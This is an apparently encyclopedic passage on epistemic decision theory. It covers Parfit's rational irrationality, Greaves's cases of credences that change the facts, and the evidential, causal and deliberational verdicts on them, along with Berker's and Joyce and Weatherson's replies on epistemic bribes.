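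An agent that could recognize each payer and adjust its credence accordingly might collect from both. But a third payer could reserve his million for agents whose credences never respond to money. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that for any decision theory, someone can design a problem that penalizes agents who follow it, so no theory does best in every setting.

An agent who follows inconclusive evidence about *p* has a credence between 0 and 1, and so loses both payers' rewards. Rinard's point that evidence is normally useful still holds in ordinary life, where mind readers are rare. If mind-reading billionaires were common, following the evidence would pay much less reliably.

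### Judging theories by results

If results depend on which payers are likely, it may seem arbitrary to leave some payers out. This objection arises in the discussion of *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?*, which concerns a predictor who can reliably predict only agents whose algorithms are simple enough. The predictor cares only about choices, but the complexity of an agent's algorithm still affects what it earns. One participant asks why anyone needs a class of fair problems, and suggests looking instead for the theory that makes the best trade-offs over the problems agents will actually face. The person who posted the question replies that studying fair problems has produced useful theories, and that designing practical algorithms for an unfair world is a separate task.

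Excusing such losses as unfair risks special pleading, because someone who can call any loss unfair can defend any theory. Two-boxers already say that Newcomb's problem gives one-boxers better opportunities.

Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) offers a more principled way to draw the line. He thinks we should test decision theories much as pharmacologists test drugs, by working out how well agents who follow each theory do on average in thought experiments. These agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to calculate, so that ignorance doesn't distort the results.

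Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what the experiment should vary. If we vary the act and keep the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If we vary the decision theory that an agent follows, starting before the prediction, agents whose theory has them take one box do far better. This doesn't vindicate evidential decision theory, because its followers take both boxes when both are transparent, so the predictor leaves them without the million too.

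Greene also rejects the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards people for being likely to take one box, whether or not that is irrational. Greene excludes cases that respond to the decision theory itself, such as a demon who kills everyone who follows causal decision theory. He compares them to a drug trial in which someone poisons every patient who receives the flu treatment. The placebo group does better, but that doesn't show the treatment fails to cure flu.

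The comparison is good, but a patient who knew about the poisoner should still refuse the treatment. Similarly, the mind reader's million doesn't show that Euclid's proof is a bad guide to prime numbers, but it may be a good reason to stop being guided by it. Excluding unfair cases makes sense when we ask whether a method works, but less sense when we ask whether to adopt it in a world where those cases occur.

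### Schelling's armed robber

A person might therefore have good reason to become irrational. Parfit (1984) describes such a case, which he names after the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed man breaks into Parfit's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens a safe full of gold. Giving in is dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from identifying his car. Parfit has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it, reels about the room, and says that he loves his children and so wants the robber to kill them. Because threats no longer work on him, the robber can only flee.

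Taking the drug is rational, since it gives the family their best chance of survival. But Parfit says that the person who takes it still acts irrationally under its influence. He calls this "rational irrationality". It is a counterexample to the claim that acting on a motive can't be irrational if it is rational to acquire the motive and irrational to get rid of it.

David Gauthier disagreed. He held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interests, and he argued that the crazy behavior is useful anyway because it convinces the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) answers by changing the story. The robber now sees Parfit take the drug and already knows what it does, so the crazy behavior isn't needed to convince him. Parfit then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This does Parfit no good, but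 it is still rational on Gauthier's view.

Parfit extends the argument to beliefs, using Gauthier's example of a demon who rewards people for beliefs about rationality. Parfit supposes that the demon rewards the belief that acts are rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. The belief would earn the reward but still be false. The demon might even reward two people for contradictory beliefs. Parfit allows that such a belief could be practically rational, but denies that the reward makes it epistemically rational.

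A pragmatist can point out that the demon rewards the belief itself, whereas the burned manuscripts in the robber case are only a side effect of a useful state. The belief therefore corresponds to the madness, which protects the family. The burning, which helps nobody, corresponds to whatever the believer does because of the belief, such as flying to Stockholm to see the tomb of Augustus. So the robber case shows only that a useful state can lead to irrational acts. To show that the state itself is irrational, Parfit has to rely on his distinction between practical and epistemic reasons, which a pragmatist like Rinard rejects.

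## Which credences should an agent choose when its credences change the facts?

Parfit can call the demon's reward practical because it is something other than truth. That answer doesn't work if the reward for a belief is greater accuracy. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves considers agents who want only accurate credences, but whose credences cause or indicate the facts they are about. She asks what such agents should believe, and whether any theory that treats accuracy as the goal gets the answers right.

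Her cases don't require agents to believe at will. Saying that an agent should "choose" a credence means that the credence ranks above the alternatives, however the agent comes to hold it.

### Five cases

- *Promotion.* Alice hopes to be promoted, but her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence, and she is too bad an actor to fake it. If her credence that she will get the promotion is *x*, her chance of getting it is 1 − *x*.
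- *Leap.* Bob is about to try to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is *x*, his chance of success is *x*.
- *Arrogance.* Dean wonders whether he is arrogant. He thinks that arrogant people tend not to suspect it, so he treats a low credence as a bad sign. On the supposition that he will end up with credence *x* that he is arrogant, his credence that he is arrogant is 1 − *x*.
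- *Embezzlement.* Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague embezzled money. The colleague, who predicts people's beliefs very reliably, had a chance to tamper with some files that Charlie has now read. If he predicted that her credence in his guilt would be *x*, there is a chance *x* that he set up a process that tosses a fair coin and, on heads, replaces the statements in the files with their negations. The files now contain *n* statements. Charlie's credence in each is 1 if he left the files alone and 1/2 if he set up the process.
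- *Imps.* Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. In a summerhouse nearby are *n* more children, who can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is *x*, each of them will come out to play with chance 1 − *x*/2.

In most of these cases, what the evidence supports is fairly clear. If Alice has a credence of 0.9, she can work out that her chance is only 0.1, so her credence is far too high. Her credence and her chance match only at 1/2. The same goes for Dean. Emily can see the child, so she should be certain that it is there, and each of the others then has a one-half chance of coming out. Charlie should be certain of her colleague's guilt. He will have predicted this and almost certainly tampered with the files, so she should have a credence of 1/2 in each statement. Bob's case is different because his chance of success will equal whatever credence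 he has.

### Weights that ignore the choice

The sums that showed why an agent should keep her credence in rain used the same weights for every credence she considered. They follow the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which the states of the world have fixed probabilities. If Cr stands for the agent's current credences, *q* for the credences she might adopt, and *L*(*s*, *q*) for the loss from having *q* in state *s*, the expected loss is

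Σ Cr(*s*) × *L*(*s*, *q*)

where Σ means adding up the results for every state.

Suppose Alice starts with a credence of 0.9. Her expected loss by this formula is lowest, at 0.09, if she stays there. But if she stays at 0.9, her chance of promotion is 0.1, and her expected loss given that chance is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. If she had started at 0.2, her expected loss by the formula would have been lowest if she stayed at 0.2.

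The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who decides not to study for an exam because he thinks studying would be wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. Like Alice, he treats the result as having a fixed probability, although his choice affects it.

Someone who wants to keep Savage's formula could look for states that Alice's credence doesn't affect, but not every set of states will work. Suppose she divides the possibilities by how accurate she will be, into "my loss will be 0.01", "my loss will be 0.81" and so on. The formula's weights for these states don't depend on her choice, so every credence has the same expected loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general version of this problem, which Lewis solved by using only what he called dependency hypotheses, which are complete accounts of how the things an agent cares about depend causally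 on what she does. "My chance of promotion is 1 minus my credence" is one, and Alice's credence doesn't affect whether it is true.

### Evidential and causal versions

Greaves adapts the two main decision theories to credences. Under evidential epistemic decision theory, the agent weights each state by its probability on the supposition that she adopts *q*. She minimizes

Σ Cr(*s* | *q*) × *L*(*s*, *q*)

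Under causal epistemic decision theory, she weights each dependency hypothesis *K* by her current credence in it, and minimizes

Σ Cr(*K*) × *L*(*K*, *q*)

where *L*(*K*, *q*) is the loss she would expect from adopting *q* if *K* were true.

Alice knows how her chances depend on her credence, so the two formulas agree. If she adopts *x*, she gets the promotion with probability 1 − *x*, for a loss of (1 − *x*)², and misses it with probability *x*, for a loss of *x*². Her expected loss is

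(1 − *x*)(1 − *x*)² + *x* × *x*² = (1 − *x*)³ + *x*³

This is 1 if she is certain either way and 0.73 if her credence is 0.9. It is lowest at 1/2, where it is 0.25. So both theories favor the credence that her evidence supports.

Bob's expected loss is

*x*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *x*)*x*² = *x*(1 − *x*)

which is highest at 1/2 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Both theories therefore tell Bob to be certain, but not what to be certain of. Confidence would save his life, as it would save James's climber, but certainty that he will fall would be just as accurate. The theories also rule out a credence of 0.7, even though it would match his chance exactly, because an event with a chance of 0.7 is hard to predict. That is a demand for more than agreement with the evidence, and whether it is a reasonable demand is a separate question.

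### Denying guilt to save the files

The theories disagree about Charlie, who faces an epistemic version of Newcomb's problem. To simplify, suppose that her colleague's predictions are perfect. If she has credence *x* in his guilt, there is a probability *x* that he tampered with the files, so each statement in them is true with probability 1 − *x*/2. She does best to give each statement that credence, at an expected loss of (*x*/2)(1 − *x*/2) per statement. On the evidential calculation, her total expected loss is

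(1 − *x*)² + *n*(*x*/2)(1 − *x*/2) = *n*/4 + (1 − *n*/4)(1 − *x*)²

With ten statements in the files, her expected inaccuracy is 2.5 if she is certain that he is guilty and 1 if she is certain that he is innocent. Under evidential decision theory, she should therefore be certain that he is innocent, despite conclusive evidence that he is guilty.

A causal theorist objects that it is too late for this to help. The colleague has either tampered with the files or left them alone. Charlie's opinion of him can't change what he did, so denying his guilt just adds a false belief. On the causal theory, she should be certain that he is guilty and base her credence in each statement on how likely she thinks it is that he tampered with the files.

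Charlie's position also illustrates an objection that Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, makes to evidential decision theory in general. Suppose a friend who shares your opinions and goals learns something he isn't allowed to tell you, but he may advise you on what to do. You should surely take his advice. Your future self, who will know more than you do now, is in much the same position as this friend. So the value you assign to an option now should equal the value you expect to assign to it once you know more.

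Suppose that Charlie will learn tomorrow whether her colleague tampered with the files. If he did, she will have a credence of 1/2 in each statement, at an expected loss of *n*/4, whatever she thinks about his guilt. If he didn't, she can be certain of every statement and lose nothing on them. Either way, denying his guilt adds one point to her loss. Charlie follows evidential theory, so she prefers to believe him innocent today, even though she can foresee that she will prefer to believe him guilty whatever she learns.

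Evidential theorists can answer that people in Charlie's position who deny the guilt end up more accurate, just as one-boxers end up richer. Arntzenius replies to this kind of argument with a case in which evidential reasoning does worse. Mary, an evidential decision theorist, bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90 percent of them. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 unit or loses 2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win it. If she will win, she would rather win 2 than 1, and if she will lose, she would rather lose 1 than 2. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 0.7 units a game. A causal decision theorist would always bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 0.7.

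Defenders of evidential theory can also argue that Charlie has misapplied it. Her belief is a sign of what her colleague predicted because both depend on what she is like, such as how she usually responds to evidence. If she already knows this about herself, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her belief, and she has no reason to deny his guilt. Philosophers call this the tickle defense, because it relies on something the agent can notice in herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that some agents don't know themselves this well. The colleague might understand how Charlie forms beliefs better than she does, and then she would still learn something about the prediction from her belief.

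### Dean changes his mind

Causal theory seems to handle Embezzlement better, but it has trouble with Arrogance. Dean's credence is only a sign of whether he is arrogant, so under causal theory he treats the probability that he is arrogant as fixed when he compares credences. If that probability is 0.3, a credence of 0.3 minimizes his expected squared-error loss, which is then 0.21.

But as soon as Dean foresees keeping this credence, he has new evidence. On the supposition that he ends up at 0.3, his credence that he is arrogant should be 0.7. Given that credence, staying at 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.37, while moving to 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, so he should move. But once he foresees being at 0.7, he has evidence for 0.3 again. Unless he starts at exactly 1/2, each choice gives him a reason to make a different one.

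Charlie has a milder form of the problem. Suppose that before making up her mind about her colleague, she has a credence of 0.6 that he tampered with the files. Causal theory then favors a credence of 0.7 in each statement, but it also favors certainty that he is guilty. Once she foresees being certain, she should conclude that he tampered with the files and lower her credence in each statement from 0.7 to 0.5.

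Evidential theory avoids this instability. It gives the same formula for Dean as for Alice, (1 − *x*)³ + *x*³, and the same answer, 1/2. It is hard to get this answer for Dean without also requiring Charlie to believe that her colleague is innocent.

### The Psychopath Button

Decision theorists had already found this kind of instability in choices between acts. Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, imagines that Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would prefer a world without psychopaths, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. He thinks he probably isn't a psychopath, and pressing the button wouldn't make him one, so under causal decision theory he should press it. Egan thinks pressing it is irrational, because Paul would be choosing the option he confidently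 expects to cause the worse outcome.

In another of Egan's cases, Mary considers shooting a man, Alfred. She has practiced and he is a large, slow target, so she thinks she would hit him. But she also knows that most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that leads them to try it and ruins their aim. Causal decision theory again favors going ahead. Egan says some people don't find shooting clearly irrational, but nearly everyone finds pressing the button clearly irrational. He doesn't go back to evidential decision theory, which he thinks has fatal problems too, and says he wishes he had another theory to offer.

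Arntzenius gives a version of the button case with numbers. If Johnny presses the button, the result is worth −100 to him if he is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't. Not pressing is worth 0. He starts with a credence of only 0.01 that he is a psychopath, so the causal expected value of pressing is

0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

and he decides to press. But pressing would be strong evidence that he is a psychopath. Once he is sure that he will press, his credence that he is one rises to 0.9, and the value of pressing falls to

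0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89

So he decides not to press. But he thinks no psychopath would refrain, so he is now sure that he isn't one, and pressing is worth 10. He regrets each decision as soon as he has made it.

Arntzenius calls his solution deliberational decision theory, and credits much of it to earlier work by Brian Skyrms. When Johnny finds that pressing looks better, he doesn't become certain that he will press. He only becomes somewhat more confident that he will, which makes him somewhat more confident that he is a psychopath. Then he recalculates, and he continues until he has no reason to change his credences any further. If his credence that he is a psychopath is *c*, pressing is worth 10 − 110*c*, which equals the value of not pressing when *c* is 1/11. He reaches that point when his credence that he will press is 10/99, or about 10 percent. (Arntzenius prints slightly different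 figures, but with those, pressing would still be worth 1.)

Johnny ends up undecided. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that an agent who is rationally undecided between several acts must find them equally good. He describes two views of this indecision. It may be a distinctive state of mind in which some chancy process below conscious thought selects the act, or it may be only the agent's uncertainty about what they will do. Arntzenius leans towards the second view. Johnny has no randomizing device in his brain, so the theory can't require him to press with a 10 percent chance. It specifies only how confident he should be that he will press. Arntzenius admits that it is odd for a decision theory to evaluate an agent's credences about acts instead of the acts themselves.

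Some philosophers reject the approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Isaac Levi's view that while people are still deciding what to do, they have no credences about what they will do. If that is right, Johnny has no credence to adjust. James Joyce replies that a deliberating person may sensibly have credences about any event, including their own acts.

Others think causal decision theory didn't need rescuing. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* argues that, given what causal theorists already accept about Newcomb's problem, the button case is not a counterexample. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* defends the theory, without Arntzenius's additions, against the case of Mary and the lesion.

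### Deliberating about a credence

Greaves applies the same idea to credences. An agent who foresees adopting *q* first takes account of what this tells her about the world, and then asks whether *q* still minimizes her causal expected loss. In symbols, *q* passes the test if

Σ Cr(*K* | *q*) × *L*(*K*, *q*′)

is at least as low for *q*′ = *q* as for any other credences *q*′ that she might adopt. The weights depend on the credences that she foresees adopting, but they stay fixed while she compares the alternatives.

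If Dean foresees having credence *q*, his evidence supports 1 − *q*, so a credence of 1 − *q* would minimize his expected squared-error loss. The two credences are equal only when *q* = 1/2, so he settles on 1/2. He can also get there gradually. Suppose he expects to end up at 0.3, sees that 0.7 would be better, and moves his expectation a quarter of the way, to 0.4. Now 0.6 would be better, so he moves to 0.45, then to 0.475, and so on towards 1/2.

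This works better for Dean than for Johnny. Johnny still has to either press the button or leave it alone, and the theory doesn't determine which he should do. Dean ends up with a credence of exactly 1/2 and has no further choice to make, because under squared-error loss only one credence is best at a time.

Deliberational theory also gives the intuitive answer for Charlie. Her belief about her colleague doesn't affect the files, so being certain of his guilt is best no matter how likely she thinks it is that he tampered with them. She foresees that she will be certain, concludes that he did tamper with them, and settles on a credence of 1/2 in each statement.

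Nothing changes for Alice and Bob, because they already know exactly how their chances depend on their credences and learn nothing new about that by foreseeing a credence. If a credence only had to match the chance once the agent had it, any credence would be acceptable for Bob. Under deliberational theory in the form above, the accuracy of the alternatives also matters, so only 0 and 1 are acceptable for him.

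The table gives the verdicts under squared-error loss. It assumes that *n* is greater than 4 and that Charlie's colleague predicts perfectly.

| Case | Credence that fits the evidence | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | Any | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Arrogance | 1/2 | 1/2 | Whatever Dean starts with, but unstable unless it is 1/2 | 1/2 |
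| Embezzlement: guilt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Embezzlement: each statement | 1/2 | 1 | Depends on how likely Charlie first thinks tampering is | 1/2 |
| Imps: child on the grass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imps: each child in the summerhouse | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Greaves concludes that a version of causal epistemic decision theory deals well with most of the cases. The exception is Imps, where all three theories give the same unwelcome answer.

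### Emily and the children

If Emily is certain that there is a child in front of her, she is right, and each of the other children has a one-half chance of coming out. Her best credence for each of them is 1/2, which gives a loss of 1/4 per child and an expected total loss of *n*/4. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, she loses one point on that proposition. But every child in the summerhouse then comes out, and she can be certain in advance that they will, so her total loss is 1.

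With ten children in the summerhouse, her total inaccuracy is 2.5 if she respects the evidence and 1 if she denies what she sees. The children are in effect offering her an epistemic bribe, since she can be perfectly accurate about ten propositions if she defies the evidence about one other. With *n* children, defying the evidence gives the lower total whenever *n* is greater than 4.

Emily can't do better by accepting part of the bribe. For credence *x* in the child on the grass, her expected loss is given by the same formula as in Charlie's evidential calculation,

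*n*/4 + (1 − *n*/4)(1 − *x*)²

The loss is lowest at *x* = 1 if *n* is less than 4, and at *x* = 0 if *n* is greater than 4. If *n* is exactly 4, every value of *x* gives a loss of 1. If accuracy about the child on the grass counted *w* times as much as accuracy about each of the others, the threshold would rise from 4 to 4*w*, but a large enough *n* could still exceed it.

A causal theorist could tell Charlie that her belief about her colleague came too late to protect the files. Emily's belief comes in time, because the children read her mind before deciding whether to come out. Denying that she sees a child therefore causes her other beliefs to be accurate, rather than merely indicating that they will be. Deliberation doesn't help either. When Dean and Johnny foresaw their choices, they learned something about themselves that undermined those choices. Emily already knows the children's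 rule, so when she foresees accepting the bribe, she learns nothing that would make her regret it. If she follows any of the three theories, she will keep denying that a child is in front of her.

The same trade-off can arise within a single proposition. It doesn't show up in Promotion because Greaves's formula for Alice's chance is symmetrical. Suppose the boss cares less about confidence, so that her chance is 1 − *x*/2. Then only a credence of 2/3 matches her chance, and its expected loss is 2/9, or about 0.222. But at a credence of 0.625, her chance is 0.6875 and her expected loss is about 0.219. She does slightly better with a credence that is a little too low, because it makes the promotion more likely and therefore easier to predict. Alice departs from the evidence much less than Emily does, but for the same reason. When credences affect the facts, an agent can reduce her expected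 loss by making the facts more predictable as well as by matching her credences to them.

### Greaves's three options

Greaves thinks Imps suggests a basic mismatch between our ordinary idea of epistemic rationality and epistemic consequentialism, which judges beliefs by how much holding them can be expected to promote accuracy. She sees three ways to respond. One is to keep looking for a decision theory that gives the intuitive answer in both Imps and the other cases. Her results make this look difficult, because the bribe leads to greater accuracy and Emily knows it. But they don't prove that no such theory exists, and several philosophers have since argued that a theory based on accuracy can imply that Emily should refuse the bribe.

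Another option is to accept that Emily should take the bribe and reject the intuition that she shouldn't. A defender could say that our intuitions come from ordinary life, where denying what we see almost never makes us more accurate about anything else. That would explain why we find Emily's denial irrational even when it makes her more accurate. But the defender has to accept that Emily can be epistemically rational while she looks straight at a child and is certain that no child is there.

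The remaining option is to keep the intuition and give up the claim that epistemic rationality consists in maximizing expected accuracy. Greaves suggests that we could still give accuracy a role by adding a side-constraint, which in moral philosophy is a rule that limits how people may pursue good results. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. Similarly, Emily should pursue accuracy, but not by defying her evidence about the child on the grass.

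One way to make such a constraint exact is to allow only credences that would fit the agent's evidence if she had them, and to choose the most accurate of those. Emily must then believe that there is a child on the grass and have a credence of 1/2 in each of the other children coming out. Charlie must believe that her colleague is guilty and have a credence of 1/2 in each statement. Alice and Dean must each have a credence of 1/2, and if Alice's chance were 1 − *x*/2, her credence would have to be 2/3 instead of 0.625. These answers all match the evidence column of the table.

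But in each of these cases, only one option satisfies the constraint, so the goal of accuracy doesn't affect the choice. It matters only for Bob, because all his possible credences satisfy the constraint and accuracy then favors 0 or 1. The constraint also needs its own justification. A consequentialist can say that following the evidence is usually a good policy because it usually leads to accurate beliefs. But that gives Emily no reason to obey the constraint, since she would be more accurate if she broke it.

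## Is it rational to accept one false belief in return for many true ones?

In Greaves's example, Emily can be certain, and right, about ten children if she denies that she sees another one. Philosophers discussed trades like this before Greaves described one in terms of credences. *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (Berker, 2013) retells a case that Roderick Firth devised in the 1970s. An atheist scientist needs a grant from a religious organization that funds only believers. He is too bad a liar to fool its review board, so he can get the money only if he comes to believe in God. With the money, he would discover many important truths and correct many of his mistakes. Carrie Jenkins and several other philosophers have used similar examples.

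The scientist wants the grant money only for the truths it will help him find. An evidentialist therefore can't dismiss the grant, as they could a millionaire's offer, on the ground that money has nothing to do with truth. Most people would still say that the prospect of a grant can't justify him in believing in God.

### The separateness of propositions

Berker thinks such cases count against nearly every form of epistemic consequentialism, because these views let gains in one place make up for losses in another. In ethics, John Rawls and others objected that utilitarians who add up happiness across people ignore the separateness of persons, since one person's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss. Berker argues that epistemic consequentialists similarly ignore the separateness of propositions. If believing in God helps the scientist find truths about chemistry, that has no bearing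 on whether his belief in God is justified. Berker thinks the objection is even stronger here than in ethics, because nearly everyone accepts some trade-offs between people, but he thinks trade-offs between propositions are never acceptable.

A consequentialist could reply that only accuracy at the present moment counts, or that a belief's effects don't count. Either restriction excludes the scientist's discoveries, which come later and depend on the money. Berker finds both restrictions arbitrary. If true beliefs are good, it is hard to see why next year's should not count today. The first restriction also still allows Emily to take the bribe, because she has all eleven credences at the same moment.

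Another of Berker's cases gets around both restrictions. A man pulls the petals off a daisy, finishes on "she loves me", and believes it. He is unusually self-aware, so he also forms three true beliefs about this belief: that he has it, that he got it from a daisy, and that he got it on a sunny Saturday. He then forms three more about each of those, and three more about each of the new ones. That makes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 true beliefs, none of which he would have had without the belief that she loves him. He has them all at once, and the first belief doesn't merely cause the others but is part of what makes them true. If we simply count truths and errors, 39 truths outweigh one possible error, even though pulling petals off a daisy is a terrible way to find out whether someone loves you.

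Berker also imagines a person who knows that exactly one of three plausible claims is false, can't work out which, and goes back to believing all three. Each claim has a probability of 2/3, so by the arithmetic used earlier for James, believing all three is worthwhile unless an error is at least twice as bad as a truth is good. If an error is that bad, the problem returns with a longer list of claims, only one of which is false. A theory that scores credences avoids the problem in this case. Someone with a credence of 2/3 in each claim has a total squared-error loss of 2/3, while someone certain of all three has a loss of 1, so the score favors the credences that the evidence supports.

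Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, think that Berker's ban on trade-offs would forbid too much. Their character Bojan has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and a credence of 0.4 that it won't. Whatever happens, one of these is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so the squared errors add up to 0.52. If he moved both to 0.5, the total would be 0.50. Accuracy theorists use this kind of argument to show that credences should obey the laws of probability. But the move makes his credence in the false proposition less accurate, raising it from 0.4 to 0.5. If gains on one proposition can never justify losses on another, he can refuse to change. Joyce and Weatherson think he should change, and they suspect that Berker's principle would undermine every argument for the laws of probability.

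Berker could agree that Bojan should change his credences, but because no evidence supports a credence of 0.4 in both a claim and its negation, not because the change improves overall accuracy. So the example doesn't refute him. But it does show that people who want to derive the laws of probability from accuracy can't simply ban trade-offs, and need some other way to explain why Emily shouldn't take the bribe.

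### Counting every proposition

Greaves scores Emily on eleven propositions, one for each child. Joyce and Weatherson object that this leaves out most of what she is committed to. If Emily takes the bribe, she becomes certain that there is no child on the grass and that the first summerhouse child will come out. This commits her to a credence of 0 in "there is a child on the grass if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out", which is then certain to be true. Before taking the bribe, she had a credence of 1/2 in that proposition, which matched its chance. The bribe makes her more accurate about some other combinations. For example, she becomes certain, correctly, that the first two summerhouse children will both come out.

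To count everything, Joyce and Weatherson consider the 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible states of the garden, each of which specifies where all eleven children are. If Emily respects the evidence, she gives no credence to the 1,024 states without a child on the grass and 1/1,024 to each of the others. Her total loss over the states is

(1,023/1,024)² + 1,023 × (1/1,024)² = 1,023/1,024

If she takes the bribe, she is certain of a wrong state and has zero credence in the actual one, so she loses one point on each, for a total of 2. The table gives the average losses under the two ways of counting.

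| | Eleven listed propositions | 2,048 states |
|---|---|---|
| Respect the evidence | 10/44 | 1,023/2²¹ |
| Take the bribe | 1/11 | 2,048/2²¹ |

So the bribe more than halves her loss on the short list but roughly doubles it over the states. Joyce and Weatherson prove that, for credences that obey the laws of probability, scoring the states gives the same ranking as scoring all 2²⁰⁴⁸ propositions built from them. With the bribe, Emily is completely right about half of these propositions and completely wrong about the other half, which is as inaccurate as anyone who obeys the laws of probability can be.

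Adding children doesn't make the bribe worth taking either. With *n* children in the summerhouse, respecting the evidence has a total loss of 1 − 1/2ⁿ over the states, which is always below 1, while taking the bribe always has a loss of 2. The result holds for squared-error loss and for any other proper scoring rule that meets three weak conditions, the main one being that moving a credence towards the truth always improves its score.

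There are ordinary reasons to score beliefs on more than a short list of propositions. Suppose Ankita is sure there will be one storm next week, on Wednesday with probability 0.75 or on Thursday with probability 0.25, while Bojan gives a zero chance of a storm every day. The storm comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, Ankita has a loss of 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125 and Bojan has a loss of 1, even though she knew a storm was coming and he didn't. If we also score them on whether a storm comes at all that week, her loss is still 1.125 and his is 2.

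However, if every proposition counts equally, anyone who is certain of a state that isn't actual gets the same score, whichever state it is. Emily, who is wrong about one child and right about ten, scores no better than someone who is certain and wrong about all eleven, though most people would call her picture of the garden much closer to the truth. A defender of the bribe can therefore say that it looks bad on the new measure only because being right about ten children doesn't improve Emily's score.

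Joyce and Weatherson's result covers only bribes that require someone to go from confidence in a truth to certainty in a maximally specific falsehood. Accepting a smaller bribe may still lower expected loss. Suppose Ankita has a credence of 0.9 in one proposition and 0.5 in another, and these match the chances. If she raises the first credence to 0.91, the second proposition becomes certain to be true and she can be certain of it. Her expected loss on the two propositions then falls from 0.34 to about 0.09, and accepting is still better if we score the states instead. Joyce and Weatherson doubt that accepting this offer is possible and note that it seems less outrageous than Emily's, but they leave a full reply for another occasion.

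This limit matters for Emily too, because she doesn't have to choose between certainty that the child is there and certainty that it isn't. Suppose she has a credence of *x* in the child on the grass, and credences in the other ten that match their chances. Her expected total loss over the states is then

1 − (1 − 2(1 − *x*)²)(1 − *x* + *x*²/2)¹⁰

This is about 0.999 if Emily is certain that the child is there, 2 if she denies it, and about 0.994 if *x* is 0.4, when each of the others has a 0.8 chance of coming out. Joyce and Weatherson have shown that she shouldn't deny that the child is there, but even when every proposition counts, she does slightly better if she doubts what she plainly sees.

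Their reply helps with only some of Berker's cases. They say they have no interest in defending someone who would accept being inaccurate now to be more accurate tomorrow, which rules out the scientist's bargain. This doesn't apply to the man with the daisy, who gains his 39 truths immediately. Their theorem doesn't settle his case either, because it concerns certainty in a falsehood, and the woman may in fact love him.

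### Having a credence and adopting it

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, keep Greaves's way of scoring but question what she applies it to. They distinguish the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it, and use an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe to explain why the two call for different standards. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes butter, the mistake is in her record. A desire is like the man's list, and we act well when we change the world to fit it. A belief is like the detective's record, which should fit the world as it is, so she wouldn't improve it by putting butter in his basket.

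Konek and Levinstein therefore judge acts and states by different formulas. For acts, they count what adopting the credences would cause. Write *c*(*w* ‖ *q*) for an agent's credence that the world would be *w* if she were to adopt the credences *q*. The loss to expect from adopting *q* is

Σ *c*(*w* ‖ *q*) × *L*(*w*, *q*)

By this standard, taking the bribe is Emily's best act. But this account evaluates belief states with Savage's formula, which ignores the effects of beliefs on the world. It counts an agent as epistemically irrational if she prefers some other belief state to her own, or ought to prefer one given her evidence.

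Savage's formula alone doesn't rule out taking the bribe. Under a proper scoring rule, any credences that obey the laws of probability have the lowest expected loss when that loss is calculated from those same credences. So if Emily were certain that no child was there, she would expect her own credences to do best. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle called Deference to Chance. If an agent knows the objective chances, and they imply a different expected loss than her credences do, her best estimate of the loss should follow the chances.

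Suppose that Emily has a credence of *x* that there is a child on the grass. Given her evidence, the chance that the child is there is 1, and the chance that each of the other children will come out is 1 − *x*/2. She therefore ought to prefer a state with exactly those credences. She is in that state only if *x* is 1, so she is irrational if she lowers *x* at all to make her beliefs about the other children more accurate.

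Suppose she has taken the whole bribe, so she is certain that there is no child on the grass and that the other ten will come out. She ought to prefer being certain of all eleven children, which would be perfectly accurate as things are. But she can't get into that state, because if she believed in the child on the grass, the others would have only a one-half chance of coming out. This would be a decisive objection if she were deciding what to do, but Konek and Levinstein think it is irrelevant to whether her present state is a good one. On their view, epistemic rationality concerns "where or where not to be, not what to do".

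They also argue that it is arbitrary to assess the accuracy that results from adopting credences but not the accuracy that results from other actions. Building the Large Hadron Collider and reading your sister's diary both lead to true beliefs, but nobody is epistemically irrational for leaving the diary closed. If we have no epistemic duty to produce accuracy by reading a diary, it is hard to see why we would have one to produce it by changing a credence. This argument provides a reason for the restriction on causal effects, which Berker said lacked one.

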